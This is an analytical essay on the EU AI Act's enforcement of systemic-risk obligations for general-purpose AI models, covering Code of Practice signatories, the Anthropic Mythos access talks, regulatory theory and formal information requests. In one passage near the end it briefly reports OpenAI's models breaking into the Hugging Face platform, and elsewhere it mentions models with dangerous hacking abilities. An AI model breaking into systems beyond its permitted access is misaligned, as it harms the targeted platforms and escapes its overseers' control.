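# Enforcing systemic-risk obligations on general-purpose AI models when dialogue and voluntary commitments fail

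## What the law requires, who enforces it and since when

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the models inside those products and places extra duties on companies whose models are capable enough to cause harm across the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces Chapter V through its AI Office.

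The AI Office prefers to start with informal meetings with companies about how they test their models and limit the risks. Most of the relevant companies have also signed a voluntary code of practice. Both depend on the companies' willingness to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had formal powers to use if cooperation fails. It can demand information, test a model, request changes, ask a company to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines.

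### Which models and which companies

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. Providers that offer a model in the EU have the same duties wherever they are headquartered, whether in California, China or France. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reproduces the current wording of these definitions.

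The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) break the legal definition into three elements. The risk must be specific to those capabilities. It must be significant, for instance because of its effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products other firms build on it.

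Under Article 51, a model has systemic-risk status if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria for that decision include the model's evaluated capabilities, number of users and access to tools, according to the Commission's questions and answers.

Capabilities are harder to measure than computation, so the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Running continuously at 10^15 operations per second, one chip would take about 317 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand chips would take a little under twelve days.

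A provider above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk, but it must demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk despite the computing power used to train it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission's guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its own enforcement on the guidelines.

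Hacker and colleagues see many problems with this scheme. They read the law as requiring a model to have high-impact capabilities and also to exhibit systemic risk as defined. Their main concern is the word "specific" in that definition. After considering three readings, they conclude, somewhat reluctantly, that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in weaker ones. Help with building biological weapons would qualify if frontier models gave an attacker much more of it than older models do, but a danger of roughly equal size in old and new models would not, however large it was. They also note that as newer models appear, a model can drop out of the "most advanced" group while remaining exactly as dangerous as before.

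These uncertainties have little practical effect while a provider cooperates. Once it stops, it can dispute every uncertain word in the definition in court. The presumption partly relieves the Commission of this burden, because the provider of a model above 10^25 operations has to rebut it.

### The four duties in Article 55

Providers of general-purpose models have some basic obligations whether or not systemic risk is present. They include technical documentation, information for the companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one. Article 55, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, then adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

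- **Evaluation.** The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, and the provider must document the results.
- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** The provider must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. The duty covers risks from the model's development as well as from its release and use.
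- **Incident reporting.** The provider must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, together with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate it must also inform national authorities.
- **Security.** The provider must give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection.

Article 55 sets no maximum level of acceptable risk, no pass mark for evaluations, and no list of adequate security controls. A provider that ran no adversarial tests would plainly be in breach, but disputes are more likely to involve a provider whose tests were fewer or weaker than the AI Office thinks the state of the art demands. That provider's position is much more arguable. Somebody has to turn the article's general wording into concrete practice before anyone can say with confidence that such a provider has fallen short.

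### What the Code of Practice does and does not do

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was published in July 2025. Its safety part names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues object that the list omits large-scale discrimination and the mass production of false information. The Code does require signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they doubt that this indirect requirement will have much effect in practice.

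Providers must comply with Article 55 whether or not they choose to sign the Code. A provider may rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties until a European harmonised standard (a technical standard that a recognised European body writes at the Commission's request) is available. A provider that follows neither has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, according to the text of the Act in *Article 55* on the website euaiact.com. A company that declines to sign therefore loses the most convenient way of showing that it has met its duties.

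Sources conflict on how much protection signatories get. Hacker and colleagues write that providers who sign and follow the Code enjoy a presumption of conformity, which would require the Commission to start by assuming that they comply. The EU legislators took the opposite view in July 2026, stating in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not grant such a presumption. Article 55 of the AI Act supports the legislators' view because it attaches the presumption to harmonised standards, not to codes. The better view is that following the Code is good but not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission can accept that a company follows the Code and still find that it has breached Article 55.

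The Code has one role in the rules on sanctions, because when the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 requires it to take into account the commitments the provider has made in a code of practice.

### The timetable

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter V, including Article 55, applies to models that reach the EU market from this date |
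| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2027 | The duties extend to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them. *Article 113* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies Chapter V, which contains the duties, and the chapter on penalties from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, which covers fines for model providers. The Commission's investigative powers are in Chapter IX, which applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. During the first year, the Commission therefore could not fine model providers under Article 101 and had no formal power under Chapter IX to demand documents or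 access to a model.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance with the Act, as the European Commission confirms in its general questions and answers. This grace period applies to individual models rather than companies, so a provider with one model from 2024 and another from 2026 already has to comply for the newer one. For this reason, the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor advised providers in August 2026 to work out the timetable separately for each model they offer. For firms that replace their leading model every few months, the grace period will mostly cover products that matter less and less.

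### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but postponed nothing for general-purpose models. It also expanded the role of the AI Office, which is now the only supervisor for many AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, and for AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Articles 75 to 75d set out the Office's new powers over these systems in detail. It can inspect business premises, make a company's commitments binding, fine a company that breaks them, and impose penalties that accrue daily until the company complies.

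None of those additions applies to models. The amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95 and from Article 99 to Article 111, so Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 remain as adopted in 2024. When one company makes both a chatbot and the model inside it, the same regulator now oversees both, but it has a fuller set of powers over the chatbot, even though the systemic-risk duties apply to the model.

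Two smaller changes affect Chapter V. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through an implementing act, which is binding secondary legislation, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The Act now also requires that the AI Office have adequate resources for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum.

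### From a first question to a fine

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission, not the national authorities, the power to supervise providers of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 89 the AI Office monitors compliance, and companies that build on a model can complain to it. Article 90 allows a scientific panel of independent experts to alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The Commission can then request documents and information under *Article 91*. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*, with access that may extend to the source code. Under *Article 93* the Commission can request measures, from a fix to the withdrawal of the model, or accept commitments from the provider and make them binding. Article 94 protects the provider's procedural rights. Under *Article 101*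 the Commission can impose a fine after it has sent the provider its preliminary findings and heard the reply. It does not have to take all the earlier steps first, because ignoring an information request or refusing access to the model is itself a ground for a fine.

The Act's definitions provide that any reference to the AI Office means the Commission, so the articles' use of both names does not divide powers between them.

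### Three reasons why a sanction may be missing

Providers that intentionally or negligently breach Article 55 now face fines of up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. People still often say that the systemic-risk duties lack binding sanctions, which can mean three different things.

From 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026, providers had legal duties but the Commission had no means of enforcing them, so the AI Office achieved what it did through talks and information that providers sent in. A provider whose breach continued past 2 August 2026 can no longer rely on the Commission's lack of enforcement powers, unless the model is old enough to benefit from the grace period.

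It can also refer to steps that are voluntary by design. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an FAQ on the change of August 2026, the European Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and expects to continue or even intensify them. A provider can decline to take part in these dialogues. It can also decline the structured dialogue, a more formal conversation that the AI Office may open before it requests information, access or measures. Refusing to talk, refusing to sign the Code of Practice and leaving the Code are not among the four grounds for a fine in Article 101. This is a limited weakness, because the duty behind each voluntary step stays in force. A provider that walks away from a dialogue may well receive a formal information request next, backed by a possible fine.

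The enforcement articles have drafting gaps, though these are narrower than a complete lack of sanctions. The Commission's power to request steps towards compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. The grounds for a fine do not expressly include breaching a commitment that the Commission has made binding. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for each day a company disobeys, in its rule on calculating the amount, but no provision empowers the Commission to impose them on a model provider. The Commission can still fine a provider for a straightforward infringement of Article 55, because the first ground in Article 101 covers infringements of the Act's relevant provisions in general. But providers' lawyers have probably noticed that the Digital Omnibus contains express clauses on broken commitments and daily penalties that apply only to AI systems.

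## Starting with dialogue

In the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office worked mainly through informal talks with companies, called technical compliance dialogues. The AI Act does not mention these talks, so it sets no deadline for them.

### A year of asking

The European Commission gives a brief account of that year in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It states that the dialogues were meant to improve how providers assess and mitigate systemic risks. It gives no example of a practice that a company changed as a result, so outsiders have little basis for judging the dialogues.

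The law required some of the information that providers sent in, such as the notices about their most advanced models. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) said it expected notice within two weeks for models already in training on 2 August 2025. It also asked companies that expected difficulty complying to come forward and explain how and when they would comply. Signatories of the Code of Practice also committed to giving the AI Office a framework describing how they manage systemic risk and a report on each model that poses such risk.

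During the year, the Commission did have one formal power under Article 52, which let it decide that a model carries systemic risk or reject a provider's argument that it does not. It had not designated any model by mid-May 2026, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026).

The Commission has good practical reasons to talk first. Article 55 leaves open what counts as adequate testing, and the people who know most about how a company tested its model work for that company. The Commission also wants contact while a model is still in training, when a fault is easier to fix than after release. The Office is also small. A Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that it has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. An office of that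 size cannot run a formal case against every provider at once.

A company will probably also speak more freely about a failed safety test if its answer does not lead to a formal case. However, informal answers are less reliable. Article 101 allows fines for misleading information, but the clause concerns formal requests and probably does not cover a false statement made in an informal meeting.

The Commission says it may use its formal powers where the dialogues "are not sufficient", but it has given no test for deciding when this is the case.

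### What a provider gains by signing the Code

A company that signs the Code mainly gets a narrower inspection. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and will trust them more because they are open about their measures. Commitments the company has carried out may also lower a fine.

Signatories also had some leniency in the first year. In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission wrote that the AI Office would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act" if they had not yet carried out every commitment. In its general FAQ, the Commission wrote more cautiously that the Office would "not necessarily" treat such a company as having broken its commitments. The leniency ended on 2 August 2026.

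A company outside the Code has to explain its compliance in more detail. Under the guidelines, it must report its measures to the AI Office and is expected to show how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares its measures point by point with those in the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, throughout each model's life. The European Commission says this is because the Office understands less about how such a company complies.

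Even companies that reject the Code are compared with it in the gap analysis. A provider that doesn't sign because it finds the Code too demanding may have to list and defend every departure from it. For the first year, though, this disadvantage was mostly theoretical. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) argues that the difference in treatment will become a real incentive to sign if the Office applies it visibly. But a formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, so the Office cannot lawfully make one only because a company declined a voluntary code.

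A company that signs can also withdraw at any time. It can instead opt out of single chapters, and then it loses the benefits of signing only for those chapters.

### Who signed and who did not

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

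An older copy of the European Commission's list had 28 names. Eight small organisations, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, have since disappeared from it, and AI Studio Delta has joined. The Commission gives no reason for the changes. None of the eight is known for building frontier models, so the list is effectively unchanged for systemic risk.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). The Commission's answer to the second complaint is that the Code imposes no obligations and that companies may comply by other means. But its spokesperson added that companies that do so "risk facing increased regulatory scrutiny", according to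 The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*. Kaplan was therefore partly right, because signing is voluntary but refusing may bring closer scrutiny from the regulator.

Meta's position is easy to misread because the company signed a different code a year later. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) explains that this code covers the labelling of AI-generated images, audio and text. It does not address systemic risk. At the end of July 2026, Soares still counted Meta as a non-signatory of the general-purpose code.

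Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The company said it "supports AI safety" in a statement carried by The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). Only the safety chapter deals with the duties in Article 55, so for those duties a partial signature has the same effect as a full one. On paper, xAI is therefore in the same position as OpenAI and Google, while Meta has to show by other means that it complies.

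### The talks over Claude Mythos

The hardest test of the year involved Anthropic, which had signed everything. In April 2026 the company announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had hacking abilities that posed a global security threat. Instead of releasing the model, it set up Project Glasswing, which gave a preview to a small group of mostly American organisations, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software first. European authorities also wanted access.

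Schaefer reported that, according to Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, the Commission had held "four or five meetings" with Anthropic by 11 May without getting it. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, had told a European Parliament hearing much the same on 6 May. She said Anthropic had signed the Code and she hoped it would honour its commitments if it released Mythos to the public. Anthropic did not attend the hearing because the invitation had come at short notice.

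OpenAI took the opposite course. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs its work with governments, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model with similar abilities, according to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Schaefer wrote that OpenAI had already shared the model, but Regnier spoke on 11 May of the company's "intent" to give access and said that talks would continue that week, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Regnier's version is safer to rely on. The Commission welcomed the offer and said that it would like a similar solution from Anthropic, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026).

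OpenAI had a commercial reason to be generous while a rival was under criticism. Schaefer reported that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds, so Anthropic may have had less freedom to say yes. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers and as little risk of leaks as possible. Law called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with Britain's AI Security Institute.

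The British institute published tests of Mythos's cyber abilities within six days, despite having no legal power to demand access, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's summary of an analysis by Farrell. Farrell argues that the British approach depends on goodwill, whereas the AI Act gives the AI Office a legal basis for oversight if Anthropic plans to offer Mythos in the EU. That is correct, but in May 2026 the EU also depended on Anthropic's goodwill and had less of it than Britain did.

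Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access in person, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Before ENISA could get access, both sides still had to agree on how it would use the model securely, Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

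On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality inside shared cloud systems, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Britain asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance". The Commission raised the matter with the White House.

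The same article lists ENISA among the bodies that lost access, which is probably a mistake. A week earlier, another Next Web article, *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*, described the agency's admission as undecided, and the Commission did not confirm any access until September.

Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that Washington relented around 1 July. Two weeks later Anthropic did appear before the Parliament, but it sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, instead of the head of public policy the committee had asked for. Greenberg said the company welcomed its "constructive conversations" with the AI Office, the Commission and ENISA. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak concluded that Anthropic "doesn't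 care about Europe". Sioli told the same hearing that a new EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI contained a blueprint for organising access to such models.

On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The agency already had OpenAI's latest models. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) indicates that selected partners had been using Mythos 5 since June. By then, the EU had waited five months from the first announcement of Mythos.

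The new enforcement powers, which had begun five weeks earlier, may not explain the outcome. Anthropic made its offer two months before they began. Regnier had said in May that the Commission would use the powers to get access if needed, but credited the result to "constructive engagement" and mentioned no formal demand. A rival's offer, anger among MEPs and American permission could each explain part of the outcome. The export order explains less of the delay than headlines suggested, because it lasted under three weeks and the announcement came ten weeks after it ended.

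Anthropic's signature on the Code did not give the EU access to the model. When access came, it went to an agency that helps defend networks against attack. The AI Office, which has to check whether Anthropic meets Article 55, was not part of the announcement.

### The theory behind talking first

The Commission's approach closely resembles a theory that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite published in *Responsive Regulation* in 1992. They argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion and decide what to do next based on the company's response. Some companies want to obey the law, others obey only when it benefits them, and one company can contain managers of both kinds. A regulator cannot tell in advance which kind it is facing. If it punishes every breach, as some then wanted, it turns willing companies into opponents, but if it simply trusts business, as others wanted, it encourages the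 less willing to cheat.

Ayres and Braithwaite drew enforcement as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the wide base, where the regulator persuades. If a company refuses, the regulator moves up to warning letters, then civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and finally its loss. It moves back down when the company cooperates. A rough equivalent under the AI Act would run from technical dialogue through information requests and model evaluations to requested measures, fines and withdrawal from the market.

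The reasoning comes from game theory. If a regulator and a company met only once, the company would do best to cheat and the regulator to punish, and both would end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Because they deal with each other repeatedly, a regulator that cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes, then forgives, can make cooperating more profitable for the company than cheating.

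A simple sum shows what this depends on. Let *s* be what a company saves by refusing, *L* the loss if the regulator imposes a sanction, and *p* the chance that it really does so. Money alone gives the company a reason to cooperate only if

*p* × *L* > *s*

A company with a turnover of €10 billion might save €15 million by testing its model less thoroughly than the law requires. The maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or €300 million, so refusing to do the full testing would pay off if the company put the chance of that fine below 5%. In the AI Office's first year, that chance was roughly zero for any breach a company could end before August 2026, so companies needed other motives to cooperate, such as protecting their reputation or staying on good terms with the future enforcer.

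This is also why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to have very severe sanctions but seldom use them, an ideal they called the "benign big gun". The more severe the sanctions at the top of the pyramid, the more cases a regulator can settle through dialogue at the bottom.

### What can go wrong with it

The oldest worry is capture. Officials who spend years in friendly meetings with the same few companies, and who rely on them for information and perhaps a later job, may come to see the public interest as the companies see it. The conditions for this exist here, since there are few providers, the talks are confidential, and the AI Office chairs the signatories' taskforce. None of this is evidence of capture, but an outsider would have trouble detecting capture if it occurred.

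Ayres and Braithwaite took the danger seriously and proposed bringing public-interest groups into the process, with the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the right to go to court. The AI Act offers much less. Companies that build on a model have a right to complain, but civil society groups have no seat in the dialogues.

Sanctions at the top of the pyramid have a different problem. They can be so severe that nobody believes the Commission would impose them. Forcing a widely used model off the market would also hurt the hospitals, software firms and public offices that had built on it, and the provider knows this. In the sum above, *L* is enormous but *p* is close to zero.

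Politics can have the same effect on smaller sanctions. In 2006 the legal scholar Christine Parker described how Australia's competition authority struggled to enforce cartel law when politicians did not back its view that the offences were serious, a problem she called the "compliance trap". The AI Office faces similar pressure from abroad. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. In the same weeks, researchers and civil society groups sent the Commission a letter urging it to use its AI powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

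When companies don't believe a regulator will use its harshest sanction, the usual answer is to have intermediate sanctions that are severe enough to matter but small enough to use. The Commission has some of this flexibility because it can set a fine at any level up to the maximum. However, it can't impose daily penalties on model providers, which a regulator could use without provoking a major confrontation.

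In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), Robert Baldwin and Julia Black also objected that a regulator may not have time to escalate step by step when the possible harm is catastrophic. This objection is serious for a law about biological weapons and loss of control over a model, but the AI Act at least lets the Commission skip steps.

The theory also assumes that the regulator can see how the company responds, which is its weakest point when applied to the AI Office. A factory inspector can return and check the machine, but an office without access to a model has to take the provider's word that the risk is under control, so it cannot tell cooperation from a polite refusal. Staff numbers matter as much as legal powers. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology,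 told a member of the Parliament that most of the roughly 40 people in the AI safety unit have technical backgrounds. Even so, LaCasse noted that some officials inside the Office considered it understaffed for a major crisis.

### The code that Twitter left

The EU has tried a voluntary code with large technology companies before. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed the first Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018, promising among other things to act against fake accounts and label political advertising. The Commission reviewed the code in 2020 and found that companies applied it unevenly and supplied too little data for anyone to check the results. A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 34 signatories, including Twitter.

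Elon Musk bought Twitter four months later. In February 2023 the signatories delivered their first reports under the new code, and the Commission publicly criticised Twitter's report as falling short of the others. Twitter left the code in May. The code had no penalty for leaving, and Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, could only reply that legal obligations were coming.

In August 2023, the risk duties of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest services, whether or not they had signed voluntary commitments. Within months, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, over content moderation, transparency and deceptive design. Christoph points out that none of the Commission's early cases under the law led to a fine in the law's first year. X received its first fine, €120 million, in December 2025, two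 and a half years after it had left the voluntary code on disinformation. The fine was for its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers data. The decision did not cover the Commission's questions about disinformation.

The escalation worked in that a law was available when persuasion failed, but it was slow and did not restore what the company had abandoned.

The voluntary code also changed in July 2025, when it became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. Taking part is still optional, but the Commission now uses the code as a benchmark for the legal duties, and independent auditors check whether signatories keep their promises. Under the law's preamble, the Commission may consider an unexplained refusal to join when it decides whether a platform has broken the law. Some companies cut back their promises before the change took effect. Google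 told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add to its search results and YouTube the fact-checking that the code envisaged.

The Code of Practice for AI models starts from a better position, because a company that leaves it must still comply with Article 55. But the AI Act has no counterpart to the preamble's line on unexplained refusals. The closest equivalent, the gap analysis, is only an expectation in non-binding guidelines. Google's retreat also suggests that companies may drop the commitments they like least just as those commitments start to matter.

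### When to stop talking

The Commission has published no test for when dialogue has failed, so the signs have to come from cases like these. The clearest sign is that meetings continue but the provider delivers nothing. By its fourth or fifth meeting with Anthropic, the Commission could report discussions but had no access and no date for getting it. Christoph warns that if the more formal structured dialogues also yield only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office is unwilling to confront them. Asking early for a specific document by a specific date helps, because a missed deadline is harder to explain away than a general lack of progress. Twitter's thin report in February 2023 was a similar sign, three months before the company left.

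Another sign is that the disagreement has moved from how to test a model to what the law requires. More talks may bring the two sides closer on testing methods. But if the provider argues that its model poses no systemic risk in the legal sense, or that Article 55 does not require such a test, the question is for a formal decision and ultimately for the courts.

It is also telling when a provider gives others access that it withholds from the Office. If a foreign institute or a commercial partner already has access, access is technically possible. The provider may still have an honest reason for the difference, most likely security. ENISA, for example, had to agree on secure arrangements before it could use Mythos. But a provider with an honest reason can name the conditions under which it would grant the Office access.

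Time matters more here than in most fields. If a company releases a model widely while questions about its safety are still open, each further week of talks benefits the company, and five months can be most of a leading model's commercial life. An incident may also show that what the company told the Office was wrong. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, the Office could check what OpenAI had told it. If a company has given a false answer, the Office should ask its next question formally, backed by the threat of a fine.

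Before escalating, the Office needs to know whether the company is refusing access or its government is forbidding it. For almost three weeks in June 2026, Anthropic could not lawfully have given a European agency access to Mythos. A fine would have punished the company for obeying its own government, and the Commission was right to take the matter up with Washington.

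## Demanding information

A formal request for information is binding, unlike an invitation to talk, and a false answer can lead to a fine even if the model turns out to be safe. The Commission sent its first formal requests under the AI Act in August 2026, three weeks after its powers began.

### What the Commission can ask for

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for the documents it must already draw up under Articles 53 and 55, such as technical documentation and safety test records. The Commission can also ask for any additional information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. That could include incident logs, internal reports or the reasoning behind a decision to release a model.

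Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. It must also mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider or its representative must reply. Lawyers may send the reply, but their client remains responsible for any errors in it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation. A file the Commission cannot open does not count as received, but the sender gets a chance to correct the problem.

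The Commission can request information before it opens formal proceedings. Each request restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can fine the provider for the conduct under investigation, up to a total of ten years. An invitation to a structured dialogue also restarts the period. The regulation does not list informal talks among the actions that do so, so a company might benefit from prolonging such talks with the Office.

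Article 91 names only the provider, so the Commission cannot use it to compel answers from an outside testing firm, a cloud company or the victim of an incident. In competition cases, the EU courts have let the Commission demand facts and existing documents since the *Orkem* judgment of 1989, but not an admission that a company broke the law. They would probably apply the same rule to requests under Article 91. The Office can safely ask for the log of every test in which a model reached the internet, but a provider could probably refuse to answer "Why did you fail to assess this risk?"

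### Simple requests and binding decisions

In several other fields of EU law, the Commission can request information by simple request or by decision. A company that receives a simple request can stay silent without risking a fine, but it must not give a false answer. If the Commission adopts a decision, it can punish silence too, usually with penalties that grow by the day, and the company can challenge the decision in court. Article 67 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces, mentions both forms.

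On 14 March 2024 the European Commission asked Microsoft about the risks of the generative AI features in its search engine Bing. Microsoft did not provide everything the Commission wanted, and on 17 May the Commission sent a legally binding request with a deadline ten days later, as it announced in *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024). If Microsoft missed the deadline, the Commission could consider sanctions, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information from Bing in DSA context*.

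The AI Act has only one form of request for information, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office headed its first letters "Simple request for information". A provider's lawyer could argue that a letter with that title is optional, as it would be under the Digital Services Act, and that Article 91 requires the letter to warn only about false or incomplete answers, not about silence.

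The argument should fail. Article 101, as the European Commission reproduces it, lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request as a ground for a fine, and it makes no exception for requests labelled "simple". Before the powers began, Commission Vice-President Virkkunen also said that requests for information "will become mandatory", according to Agence Europe. Still, the Office could easily avoid the dispute by dropping the word "simple" and mentioning in every letter the fine for not replying.

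Fining a provider for withholding information would take time, because the Commission would first have to send preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching Article 55 itself. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the maximum fine for withholding information is much lower than for the main offences, so a platform with something serious to hide may pay less by not disclosing it.

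### What Facebook told the Commission about WhatsApp

The Commission's best-known case about a misleading answer comes from merger control. In August 2014 Facebook asked it to approve the purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion. The Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could combine the two services' user data. Facebook said in its original filing, and again in answer to a request for information, that it had no reliable way of matching the accounts automatically.

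The Commission approved the purchase that October. Two years later, WhatsApp announced it might link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that such matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined the company €110 million. Facebook said the errors were unintentional, but EU merger law also punishes negligence, as Article 101 of the AI Act does. The Commission lowered the fine because the company had cooperated and admitted the breach.

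The merger approval stood because the Commission had also found that the deal would not seriously harm competition even if Facebook could match the accounts. Under the AI Act's procedural rules, the Commission can reopen a case it closed on the basis of misleading information. The Act also caps the fine for misleading information at 3% of turnover, compared with 1% under merger law.

But the Commission discovered the problem only because WhatsApp publicly changed its product. A false statement about an internal safety test might never be discovered this way. Even with the public announcement, almost three years passed between the first false statement and the fine, which was well under 1% of the purchase price. The case is good evidence that the Commission will punish a misleading answer once it finds one, but much weaker evidence that the threat of a fine makes companies truthful.

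The Commission also pursues companies that leave requests unanswered. According to the law firm Sorainen, the Commission has taken the preliminary view under the EU law on foreign subsidies that the online marketplace Temu failed to comply with several requests about its EU activities, IT systems and business records. Temu can still contest that view.

### The first requests under the AI Act

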